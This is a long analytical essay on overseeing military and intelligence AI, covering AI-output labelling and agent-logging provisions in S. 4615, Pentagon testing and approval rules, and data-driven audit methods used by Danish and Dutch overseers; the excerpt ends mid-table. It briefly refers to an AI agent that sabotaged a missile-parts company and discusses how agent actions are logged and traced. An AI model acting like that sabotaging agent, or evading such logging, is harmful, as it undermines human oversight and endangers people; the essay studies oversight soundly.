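Two sections of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, S. 4615, would add pieces of a decision record. Section 706 concerns intelligence that could reasonably help develop or inform lethal targeting. Within 60 days of enactment, the Director of National Intelligence would have to set a policy requiring a label on any AI output used to develop it. The label must show:

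- that someone used AI;
- which system or model it was;
- how, or for what task, they used it;
- whom to contact with questions about the data, access or performance.

The label must stay with the resulting data or document and be prominent to anyone who later handles it on an intelligence community system. Without the label, an analyst at another agency might mistake a model's output for a colleague's finding, or count two reports as independent when both came from the same model. The office of Senator Mark Kelly, who wrote the provision, expects labels to prompt users to do extra checks where appropriate. If the agencies also made the labels searchable, a reviewer who found a fault in one model could list the other intelligence produced with it.

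In the warehouse case, though, the label would give only the model's name and a short description of its task. It need not give the version, and it would leave out the images, the score, the deleted sentence and the 50 seconds. Staff may also stop noticing labels once AI has translated or summarised nearly everything they read. Naming the task should help a little, because "translation" needs a different kind of check from "target selection".

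The provision's text is also narrower than its sponsor's description. Kelly's office says the label will be visible to all users, including military personnel, but the bill guarantees this only on "a system of the intelligence community". If an officer copied the nomination into a military command's targeting system, the bill would not clearly require the label to be copied too.

Section 703 is broader but mostly calls for studies and guidance. The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer would examine whether the agencies should identify all intelligence that AI generated or materially changed, and how to preserve that information as the intelligence moves through the system. The bill sets no deadline for this study. Within 180 days, it requires a process for tracking incidents, but only those that compromise an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. That would include a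 hacked model, but probably not an intact model that mistook furniture for drone parts.

The section's firmest rule would bar the Director from letting any outside department or agency use the intelligence agencies' information in an AI agent until a review is complete. The Director would have a year to review whether the intelligence agencies' identity and access controls can handle AI agents, including whether each action by an agent can be traced to a cleared person on whose behalf it acted. The bill does not place the same restriction on the intelligence agencies' own AI agents.

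After the review, the Director would issue guidance on agents and would have to "consider" requiring documentation of each agent's permissions and data sources, notice of important changes, and logs of its actions and the inputs behind them. A Director who considered logging and decided against it would apparently have complied.

The definition leaves out software that only informs or advises a person. A model that reads a prepared file and recommends a target would therefore fall outside the agent rules, even though its output could lead directly to a strike. A system that searched databases itself before making the same recommendation would probably fall inside them, because it acts on information systems. This is an odd place to draw the line for a reviewer, who would need the same record in both cases.

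### Proposals for the military

Proposals for the armed forces come closer to a full duty to record. Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from deploying "high-consequence" AI, including software that recommends targets for lethal operations, until a senior official confirms in writing that it meets a list of requirements. These include logging and record retention good enough for oversight, investigation and after-action review, so the Pentagon could not deploy a tool on a promise to add logging later.

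Kelly's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), is more specific about what must be recorded. Systems would have to keep target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. That would cover much of the warehouse record, including the deleted sentence. But the duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and "decision logic" is a risky term given the experiments on written reasoning. A contractor might satisfy it by saving the model's own explanation, although a reviewer would learn more from the data and a frozen copy of the model.

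In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar requirement, covering target selection data and logic, into its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, for the Arms Control Association, that the House draft was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House text would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports or recommends the use of force. Those guidelines could require all nine items, but the Pentagon could also drop them without asking Congress.

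## The view that overseers need direct access and their own software

A record with all nine items helps reviewers only if they can access it. Most reviewers send the agency a request, an official decides which files answer it, and the reviewer reads those files. Supporters of direct access think reviewers who work this way will always be behind, so they want overseers to log into agencies' systems, choose their own material and examine it with their own software.

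An agency can mislead a reviewer without acting in bad faith. The official who handles the request may not know that another office keeps a second log, and the reviewer can ask only for records they have heard of. Requesting the log for the FBI's filter could not have exposed the filter, because no log existed. A reviewer who makes a request also reveals to the agency what they suspect, and then has to wait for an answer. If the imaginary agency with a million AI-assisted decisions a year takes five weeks to reply, it will make nearly 100,000 more decisions in that time.

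Direct access also lets reviewers apply a simple test to every entry in a database, rather than only to the sample of files they have time to read. A program could go through a million decisions in minutes and list every target that a commander took less than ten seconds to approve. Reviewers would still need to read samples to find faults that nobody can express as a rule, such as a summary that leaves out the one dissenting source.

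### Tools for testing a whole database

In *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (2019), Vieth and Wetzling, two researchers from a Berlin think tank, set out a detailed plan for working this way. They drew on interviews with overseers, police data specialists and financial supervisors, and proposed seven tools, some of which overseers were already using.

One tool tests the filters that are supposed to remove communications many laws protect, such as those of the country's own citizens or of lawyers and their clients. The reviewer lists details that should no longer be in the agency's database, such as phone numbers with the domestic country code, and a program searches everything the agency has stored for them. The reviewer then checks whether each match is a filter failure or a lawful exception. Repeated tests give an error rate. The reviewer can keep the list secret so that the agency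 cannot delete just those entries beforehand.

The method is weakest for people whose phone number does not identify them, such as a citizen abroad with a foreign phone. But it would adapt well to targeting. A program could compare every building that an AI system nominated as a target with a list of schools and hospitals, and a reviewer could investigate each match.

Another tool searches access logs for unusual behaviour. It learns what normal use looks like, then flags an analyst who suddenly opens ten times as many files, or someone who logs in from an unusual place. The reviewer can replay that person's searches in order, which sometimes shows an innocent reason. Vieth and Wetzling warn that broad rules could overwhelm overseers with false alarms. If an agency logs 10 million actions a year, a rule that flags one in 1,000 produces 10,000 alerts, which is about a year's work for one reviewer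 at ten minutes each. Flagging one in 100 would require 11 reviewers.

Deletion rules suit automatic checks because an agency either deleted the data on time or did not. The software compares each deletion with the legal deadline and looks for unusual spikes in deletions. If a warrant allowed the agency to keep some data for six months, a reviewer would want to know why someone deleted it by hand after four. A burst of deletions just before an announced inspection would justify a visit. But a deletion log does not reveal copies. Data that an analyst has moved into a separate workspace may never expire, so the reviewer also has to search there. Deleting a dataset also does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

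The plan also includes a tracker that links each piece of data to the warrant that allowed its collection. A reviewer could start from a finished intelligence report and work back to the warrant, or find warrants that an agency obtained and never used. The tracker could also compare the written justifications to find ones that are suspiciously similar, since officials who approve warrants told Vieth and Wetzling that agencies sometimes paste the same wording into each one.

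All of these tools except the filter test depend on good logs. Overseers told Vieth and Wetzling that log quality varies greatly. An entry that reads "file changed", without recording who changed it, when, or how, is nearly useless. Emil Bock Greve, who then ran the secretariat of Denmark's oversight board, said overseers must also check that the logging tools record everything. An overseer who had checked this at the FBI might have noticed the filter years earlier.

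### How Denmark decides where to look

Even with these tools, a small body cannot examine every system. The Danish Intelligence Oversight Board had five members and nine staff when Vieth and Wetzling described its method, which it adapted from financial auditing. The board lists every system it knows of, scores each from 0 to 12, and uses the scores to plan its year.

Suppose the board learns of a new AI tool that ranks intercepted messages. It might score the tool like this:

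| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| How important is the system, given its data, its staff and its degree of automation? | Highly important | 2 |
| Does anyone check that its use is lawful? | Yes, but without useful logs | 1 |
| Does the agency audit it internally? | Unknown | 3 |
| Has the board inspected it before? | No | 2 |
| **Total** | **Medium risk** | **8** |

Further questions add points for errors found by earlier checks, but no checks are known in this case. An answer of "unknown" adds as many points as "no", so an agency gains nothing by not disclosing its audits. If the agency showed the board a satisfactory audit that found no errors, the score would fall to 5, in the "limited" band.

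The method's main weakness is that a careless internal audit that found nothing could lower the score as much as a careful one. Agencies may also learn to predict which systems the board will visit. Vieth and Wetzling suggest combining the plan with unannounced inspections. The board also makes extra test visits when it suspects that its list of systems is incomplete, and counting the servers in a room can reveal one that nobody mentioned.

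### Who can already log in

Vieth and Wetzling counted six European bodies with direct access in 2019, in Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain. The Danish, Norwegian and British overseers used terminals on the agencies' premises, while the Swiss could log in from their own office. The Swedish inspectorate reportedly ran statistics on deleted material. In Britain, inspectors could search MI5's internal requests to use bulk communications data. For example, they could find every request containing the word "journalist" and judge whether each was justified.

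Overseers publish little about their software, so outsiders cannot tell how far the remaining tools have spread since. The Dutch CTIVD, which oversees the general intelligence service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD), has published the most useful detail. Staff of both services must answer the CTIVD's questions, under oath if necessary, and the committee can bring in outside experts.

According to the CTIVD's *ICT unit and technical investigation*, the committee built its technical unit by hiring one technology adviser in 2016, a data specialist in 2018, and a cyber security specialist and an IT architect in 2019. The unit runs its own investigations and helps the legal staff with theirs. For one study of interception filters, it drew a sample from both services' databases to test the investigators' conclusions. It also began taking technical samples of the services' data reduction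 system and of their automated analysis of metadata, the information about who contacted whom and when.

By early 2026 the whole CTIVD had 30 people and a budget of about €4 million, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Its investigators can search the services' systems themselves instead of requesting files and waiting for them. They often look there for policies, recorded messages and other documents, then interview staff about what they found. At least twice a year they sample the services' decisions on whether to report software flaws that the makers do not yet know about.

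Investigators cannot always surprise the services. Dutch law requires the committee to announce each investigation to the responsible ministers and to parliament, so the services learn the subject, though not which records the investigators will open. The committee can do preliminary research in a service's systems first, as it did before shaping its inquiry into how the MIVD protects secrets.

Even with direct access, the committee (CTIVD) took about 22 months from September 2024 to publish an in-depth study of bulk datasets, large collections that mostly concern people of no intelligence interest. According to an English summary by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes* (2026), too many people had access to too much data, and the services kept data too long and used it for purposes the law did not allow. The group's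 *The intelligence services want more power* (2026) adds that staff had repeatedly opened a sensitive dataset without authorisation, and that the services used data to develop AI. Bits of Freedom campaigns against wider surveillance powers, but an overseer can check specific findings like these in access records. A more focused study went faster. The committee announced new work on bulk interception in December 2025 and completed *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens* (2026), on how the filters work, the following July.

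Staff shortages also slowed the committee. In 2022 the government promised the CTIVD ten more posts, but it could not fill most of them until 2025 because it had no room for the new staff. For part of 2025 its complaints department had too few members to make decisions, and it began preparing inquiries into staff reports of misconduct only at the end of that year.

Most of the committee's findings are advisory, so it can't always stop a problem it finds. Its complaints department can bind the services, and about:intel's *Spotlight* reports that it first did so when it ordered them to delete bulk datasets. A temporary law has also given the committee binding powers over a few subjects, including some hacking operations and how long the services may keep bulk data. The government now plans to merge the committee with the body that approves operations in advance. The new organisation could then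 compare what an agency promised in its application with what its systems show it did.

### What governments object to

Governments raise several objections to direct access, and Vieth and Wetzling take the risk of duplicated work most seriously. Agencies already audit their own logs and know them better than any outsider could. An overseer with four technical staff would waste their time by having them rebuild the agency's whole compliance system. Vieth and Wetzling would have agencies run most of the basic checks while overseers test the results and make some searches of their own. This division of work seems right because a few independent tests can show whether the agency's many checks are reliable.

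Security concerns are also reasonable, because each additional terminal gives spies another way in. Vieth and Wetzling reply that overseers in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway have protected their equipment, and that trained staff who follow the services' own rules are no easier to hack than intelligence officers. They knew of no leak from a judicial or expert oversight body. This is weak evidence, because successful spying may go undetected, but it gives no reason to think overseers are unusually careless.

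Overseers who help design a system may be reluctant to criticise it later. They also risk becoming partly responsible for decisions that belong to the government. Read-only access reduces this danger, because a reviewer who can search a targeting system but not change it takes no part in targeting decisions.

Cost is a weaker objection. According to Vieth and Wetzling, Germany's main federal intelligence services had a budget of about €1.4 billion in 2018, while the secretariat of the country's parliamentary panel and its surveillance commission had €3 million, about 0.2% of that. *Intelligence Oversight in the Age of Digitalization*, by DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises on security institutions, likewise finds that overseers get less support than the agencies in keeping up with technology.

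### American tools, mostly for open records

In the United States, the inspector general for the intelligence community has the legal half of direct access without the technical half.

American auditors have gone further with civilian records. In January 2023 the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of federal inspectors general, reported that it had screened more than 33 million applications for pandemic loans and found 69,323 questionable Social Security numbers used to obtain $5.4 billion in payments. The software worked well partly because another agency could confirm whether a number matched a name, whereas no similar register exists for confirming that a warehouse held drones.

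GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, is a broader plan for how the office will use AI in its own audits and administration. GAO rated its progress in each of five areas on a scale from foundational through developing to advanced.

| Pillar | What GAO plans | Its own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Boards and policies that decide who may use AI, and for what | Developing |
| Mission-driven use | A standard review of every proposed use, pilots for the broad ones, and a public inventory | Developing |
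| Data and infrastructure | Cleaner data, records of where data came from, and secure systems | Foundational |
| Workforce | AI training for all staff, and more specialists | Developing |
| Continuous monitoring | Tracking of costs, performance and results, with power to stop a failing tool | Developing |

The low rating for data is justified, because much of what GAO knows is in the working papers of past audits, which software cannot easily search. The rating for monitoring looks too high, because GAO still has to create the process for tracking costs and benefits and the thresholds for judging its tools.

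GAO also set a rule for AI-generated content in its audit work. A person must review it before use, staff must ground it in verifiable sources, and GAO must disclose it. This is a good rule for any overseer, though the review can become routine, as an officer's approval of a target can. An audit office that expects agencies to record what a person changed in a model's output should keep the same record itself. GAO promises to hold itself to the standards it applies to others, and it plans to require staff to document the sources for each AI use and how the data changed.

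The strategy never mentions classified work, so it does not explain whether the tools will run on secret networks or how auditors might use them on restricted programmes. GAO may have separate plans for this, but its public plans would mostly help with records that it can already obtain and search in an ordinary office. ODNI's limits on GAO's access would keep even an excellent tool from reaching the most sensitive intelligence records.

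Legislators have even less time. Caputo (2026), a law professor at Johns Hopkins, argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could let Congress, the courts and the public question very large government records at much lower cost. Agencies have become too technical for generalists to follow, so overseers have often settled for checking that the paperwork exists. Caputo thinks software could translate the technical material and identify the assumptions a decision depends on. For example, an aide with one afternoon could search 200 test reports for any that used images from the wrong region, instead of reading only two of them.

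The argument is strongest for the civilian agencies that Caputo mainly has in mind, because companies and campaigners also read those agencies' public records and will object if an AI summary misses something. No outsider would correct a mistaken summary of a secret file. A committee would therefore need to measure how much its tool overlooks, and an aide would still have to read the original documents before accusing anyone.

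### The Senate's search of CIA files

The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme shows why large inquiries need software and why it matters who runs the computers. The committee opened the study in March 2009 and approved the full report, of more than 6,000 pages, in December 2012. It published a declassified summary two years later, almost six years after the study began.

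The CIA supplied more than six million pages. At two minutes a page, one person reading full time would need about 133 years. A machine that processed five pages a second would take two weeks, though someone would still have to judge the results. According to Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, the documents arrived without an index, and staff had to ask the CIA for a search tool.

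The CIA also provided the room and the network. It would not send the records to the committee's secure offices, so Senate staff worked in a building the agency had leased in Virginia. Contractors checked each document before the staff could see it. In 2010 the CIA removed material from the system that the staff had already received, which Feinstein put at about 920 documents or pages.

In early 2014 the CIA suspected that Senate staff had obtained internal drafts the agency had never meant to share. CIA employees searched the network to find out how. That July the CIA's inspector general reported that five of them, two lawyers and three technical staff, had improperly entered the committee's part of the network or caused others to do so. Security officers had also run a keyword search of all the majority staff's emails on the system and read some of them. The CIA's director, John Brennan,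 apologised to the committee's leaders. A review board Brennan appointed later recommended no discipline, partly because the two sides had never signed clear rules for the network.

The CIA had good reason to find out how restricted drafts had reached the Senate's side of the network. But it was investigating the people who were investigating it, on a system it administered, so it could see their notes and emails as well as the documents. An agency that hosts an overseer's AI tool could learn even more, because the questions a reviewer asks a language model largely reveal what the reviewer suspects.

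### Computers that belong to the overseer

An oversight body that wants to avoid this needs to control its own machines. It can copy records from an agency's system and study them offline. Vieth and Wetzling note that the agency can no longer alter such a copy, and that the overseer can use any software it likes. With live access, the data are more complete and the reviewer can examine an operation while it is under way. Vieth and Wetzling recommend using both. A reviewer might find a suspicious pattern on the agency's terminal, export the relevant logs and do the sensitive analysis elsewhere.

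To examine secret records with its own software, an overseer needs a locked and approved room, staff with the right clearances, and computers with no internet connection. It cannot use a commercial chatbot that sends each prompt to its supplier, so it would need a model whose weights it can keep on its own machine. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 30 gigabytes and fits on a single professional graphics card. The most capable commercial models need far more equipment, and their makers seldom provide the weights, so the overseer may have to use a weaker model than the agency does.

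Isolating the machine slows maintenance, because someone has to carry in each update, scan it for malicious code and test the new version before anyone relies on it. The overseer also needs its own technicians, because an agency's technicians could read whatever was on the machine. A small office might share the machine and the technicians with other inspectors general, provided each office's questions stay private.

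Compartments are harder to deal with. A compartment is a secret programme with its own list of people who may know about it, and even senior intelligence officers do not have access to all of them. A single database of every compartment would be a valuable target for spies. It could also leak secrets through a language model, which might use a document from one programme to answer someone cleared only for another. The software must therefore check a person's permissions before the model retrieves anything. Filtering the finished answer is too late because the model has already used the secret.

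A safer method is to send the same question to each compartment separately. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether one version of a translation model makes unusual mistakes. Cleared staff run the same test in three programmes and report only the totals: 12 errors in 300 documents, 9 in 250 and 40 in 400. The third rate is more than twice the others, so someone with access to that programme can look for the cause, and nobody has to combine the documents. This works less well for rare events, where a total of one may reveal an operation. It also fails if a mistake can be found only by comparing two programmes, such as when both have relied on the same unreliable informant, so at least a few reviewers would need access to everything.

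Foreign intelligence is also subject to originator control, under which the service that supplied a document decides who else may see it. An agency could use this rule to keep an overseer away from any operation with an ally. But about:intel reports that the rule does not stop the Finnish Intelligence Ombudsman from seeing all material on Finland's intelligence cooperation with NATO.

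## The view that agencies' own controls should carry the load

Some people want the main safeguards inside the agency, where lawyers, testers and commanders can stop a faulty tool or a mistaken strike before it does harm. They argue that most outsiders review a decision only after it has been made, and that each additional person with access to a secret programme could leak it. Committees and inspectors general would check that the agency's safeguards work.

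### The case for relying on insiders

Outside review is usually too slow to prevent harm. US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, while the Dutch CTIVD needed about 22 months for one in-depth study.

Delay can also cost lives. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, makes this argument most bluntly in its AI strategy of 9 January, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.) In a speech that month, quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Hegseth said staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years" were unacceptable. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy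 when faced with a fast-moving threat", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*.

Whether delay is the greater risk depends on the tool. Suppose a new defensive system would save one life a week, so eight more weeks of testing would mean eight more deaths. If testing has a one in ten chance of catching a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people, it saves five lives on average, and the military should skip it. If the chance is one in five, testing saves ten lives on average, and the military should wait. The strategy gives no such estimates.

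Insiders also know more about a decision than outside overseers do. A commander can ask what other intelligence supports a target, and an agency lawyer can question the analyst the same afternoon. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told the same outlet that new technology can make an AI policy outdated within six months. An agency can usually rewrite its own rules faster than Congress can amend a law.

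The argument about leaks is sound for small programmes. If each reader had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, 50 more readers would add about five percentage points to the yearly risk of a leak from a programme known to 30 people. They would add very little to the risk for Maven, which already has more than 100,000 users.

### What the January strategy changes

The strategy leaves in place any requirement that Congress has written into law, and it does not abolish testing or mention Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. But it lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers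 to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress".

The strategy also sets several deadlines, including one that requires the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to arrange for suppliers' latest models to be ready for deployment within 30 days of public release. Meeting this deadline becomes a primary criterion for buying models. Thirty days is ample time for automated tests, but probably too short for a trial in which officers use a model in realistic exercises and testers then check the officers' decisions.

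The office must also measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and effect. The strategy calls for benchmarks of model "objectivity", but it does not require anyone to measure how often a tool is wrong once it is in use. A programme manager whose budget depends on heavy use has little reason to volunteer for a longer test.

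The strategy also gives one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, a great deal of influence. The under secretary sets up the Barrier Removal Board, and the AI office has reported to the same official since August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Under Directive 3000.09, the under secretary also oversees the standards for developmental testing and is one of three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The current under secretary, Emil Michael, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Some independence remains, because other officials make the later decision to field a weapon and a separate director approves operational test plans for major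 programmes.

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out the most detailed of these internal controls. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets an operator has selected.

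Suppose the Navy wants an uncrewed boat that can find and sink enemy missile boats without an operator choosing each one.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What they must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgement and keeps attacks within a set time and area; test plans exist; lawyers have done a preliminary review |
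| Testing | The Navy, under Pentagon-wide standards | The boat works in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it |
| Legal review | Navy lawyers, with the Pentagon's general counsel | The weapon is consistent with US and international law, especially the law of war |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | The tests and final legal review are complete, operators have proper training and can switch the boat off, and monitoring is in place |
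| In service | The Navy, with the Pentagon's testing officials | Whether changes to the software or surroundings call for new tests |

The Navy would need both approvals again if it substantially changed the boat's algorithms, mission, targets or operating area. This is better than a single approval at launch, because an update can introduce a new fault. But the rule is hard to combine with frequent model updates, unless officials decide that most of them are not substantial.

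Many weapons are exempt from the senior approvals, including supervised systems that defend a crewed base or ship from a sudden or massed attack by shooting at incoming equipment, such as drones. The directive therefore already has a faster route for the case where delay is most obviously dangerous.

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and the classification depends partly on how the military intends to use a weapon. A drone that can choose its own targets might avoid senior approval if the service planned to use it only against targets that operators had picked. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. The directive does not cover cyber tools or software that is not itself a weapon, so it would not apply to the agent that sabotaged the missile-parts company or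 the model that nominated the warehouse.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals in cases of "urgent military need". The officials who would otherwise review the weapon are the ones who may ask for a waiver, and the directive sets no expiry date for waivers.

Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to report every year until 2029 on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A law for fiscal 2026 also requires that Congress be notified of waivers issued under the directive. It is unclear whether that would cover a testing requirement that the Barrier Removal Board waived under its separate authority.

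### What is left of the 2024 framework

Autonomous weapons are a small part of national security AI. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued broader rules in National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework. EPIC describes the framework's three main parts: a list of prohibited uses, a category of high-impact uses needing extra scrutiny, and minimum practices for managing risk. Agencies also had to inventory their high-impact uses every year. The other controls depend on this inventory, because nobody can check whether a tool was tested without knowing that it exists.

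None of this appears to remain in force as presidential policy. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 "rescinds and replaces" the old memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework accompanied the old memorandum and is the most obvious example of such guidance. Rules that individual agencies wrote to carry out the framework may survive for a while, because under the new memorandum agencies are to update their policies only after further guidance appears.

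| Replacement | Due date | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Updated Directive 3000.09 | 3 September 2026 | Revise the rules for autonomous weapons, with a review every year |
| Governance policy for national security AI | 3 September 2026 | Set "implementation and reporting requirements" |
| Classified annex | 3 September 2026 | Deal with sensitive issues |
| Standard testing methods | 3 October 2026 | Give agencies common ways to test and verify AI |
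| Joint strategy on risk | 3 October 2026 | Set baseline security practices |

The Pentagon had not announced a new version of Directive 3000.09 by early December, so the 2023 text still appears to apply. The governance policy could restore much of what the framework required. Under the memorandum, the policy's drafters are to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules include inventories and extra safeguards for high-impact uses. The annex may already exist in secret.

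People disagree about how much has changed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military too dependent on single suppliers. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) presents the new memorandum as part of a more cautious turn by the Trump administration.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, presents two former officials' assessments of the memo. Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, approves of bringing tests inside the national security agencies, with a dedicated test range and accountability "where authority already lives". Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, finds more continuity than change. That is fair as a comparison of principles, since both memorandums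 make people responsible for what AI does. But auditors lose a lot, because they can check whether an agency completed a required risk assessment and have much less to go on if the rule requires only that AI be consistent with civil liberties.

Hegseth's January speech left another rule in doubt. Directive 3000.09 still requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. One of these, "equitable", means taking deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. But Hegseth said "gone are the days of equitable AI". If a tester finds that a model wrongly flags young men more often than other people, the tester could reasonably wonder whether to report it as a fault.

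Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried about the speed of the rewrite. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 12 June that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked how the new directive would prevent such incidents. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the current directive, which leaves outsiders little to compare the new one with.

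### The Dutch dispute over prior approval

The Netherlands has some of the strongest outside controls, and its government now wants to loosen them. According to DutchNews' *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law* (2026), the AIVD and MIVD must currently ask permission every three months to keep tracking a person. Plans set out by defence minister Yesilgöz would instead let the services designate a whole organisation as an adversary and collect data on people connected to it without prior permission.

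The minister says this is for "obvious adversaries", such as Russia, China and groups that attack Dutch infrastructure online. The argument has some force, because the services would need 800 permissions a year under the present rule to track 200 people in a Russian hacking organisation, and few of those reviews would produce new information about the threat.

Hugo Hillenaar, who chairs the CTIVD, objects mainly to how far a designation could spread. If a university worked with a designated organisation, nobody would separately assess whether the services needed to investigate a particular employee. Hillenaar also fears that the services could use bulk datasets without limit or share them with foreign agencies. The services can buy stolen data, so these datasets could include health screening records or customer details from the hack of Odido, a telecoms company. He warns that the changes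 could threaten the democratic rule of law.

DutchNews reports that the services could also analyse a bulk dataset with AI first and decide later whether staff may see it. This treats analysis by software as less intrusive than reading by a person. But if the software produces a list of suspicious names, it has already singled those people out, and the list gives the services a reason to let staff look at the data. The FBI made a similar mistake with its unlogged filter.

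The government's case is good for a hostile military unit but poor for a university that works with a designated organisation. A narrower law could drop the repeated permissions only for members of the hostile organisation. The CTIVD also recently found that too many staff already had access to too much data in bulk datasets under the services' own controls, which is another reason for caution.

### Auditing the controls instead of the decisions

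Critics object that the people bound by internal controls can also change or waive them. The president replaced the 2024 framework simply by signing a new one, and the Barrier Removal Board can set aside testing rules that slow the projects its own leader oversees. Even controls that stay in place may do little, since GAO found in 2026 that Pentagon project teams did not always follow them. Horowitz, who favours accountability through the chain of command, accepts that it works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

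Congress can protect a control by putting it into law, because the board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's draft defence bill would do this for some of the testing rules in Directive 3000.09. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. Nguyen also wants Congress to write the June memorandum's main safeguards into law and fund independent evaluation. Putting controls into law makes them less flexible, as Rounds's remark about outdated policies suggests, so a law should probably require a test and leave the method to the testers.

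Supporters of internal control have a good answer to the rest of the objection, which is that outsiders can audit the controls and leave individual decisions to the agency. Suppose software at the imaginary agency makes 2,500 faulty recommendations a year and staff catch 60% of them, leaving the 1,000 faulty decisions in the earlier example. Six reviewers who read 2,995 files would expect to find three of these decisions. If they instead persuaded the agency to improve its checks so that staff caught 90% of the faulty recommendations, they would prevent 750 faulty decisions a year.

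Auditors could measure the catch rate by planting 100 recommendations that they know to be wrong and counting how many the staff reject. The software would withdraw each one before anybody could act on it. If staff rejected 60, the true rate would probably lie between 50% and 69%, which is precise enough to show that the check is weak. The test would also show whether officers who accept 98% of a system's advice are still checking it, which auditors cannot learn from old files. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and staff might become more careful if they knew a test was under way.

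Supporters of the other views accept much of this division of labour. Vieth and Wetzling, who support direct access, would have agencies run most of the basic checks. Bogen would let an oversight board that could not examine the inside of a model confirm that the agency had done so. Even the 72-hour notice that Malik and colleagues propose depends on an internal review the government has already completed. People who want better records or more technical staff can agree too, because an audit of controls needs both.

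They would still want some individual decisions reviewed. An auditor has to examine some to find out whether a control works, and has to choose them without the agency's help. Those who want earlier notice would also insist on being told of every waiver of a test for a high-impact tool, since a control the agency has switched off leaves nothing to audit. Some decisions are too serious to treat as part of a catch rate. A committee asking why US forces bombed a school in Iran needs the file on that strike, however well the targeting staff did in a test.

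## What outside reviews of AI programmes have been able to find

Several oversight bodies have now examined how armed forces and intelligence services use AI, and their published findings indicate how much outsiders can discover with present methods. Although the work is secret and the software is hard to explain, reviewers have been quite good at finding out whether an agency is organised to control its AI. However, they have published almost nothing on how often the software is wrong.

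### Asking officials

The broadest recent American review is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill had directed GAO to examine how the Pentagon was implementing its guidance on "responsible AI", the department's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, which, according to NPR, mainly stress department-wide oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

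GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. The 10 were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, and the commands for special operations and cyber operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Two of the agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, do intelligence work, an area where GAO often struggles to get access, so it got at least some answers there. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

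EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results.

| Subject | What the 10 respondents reported |
|---|---|
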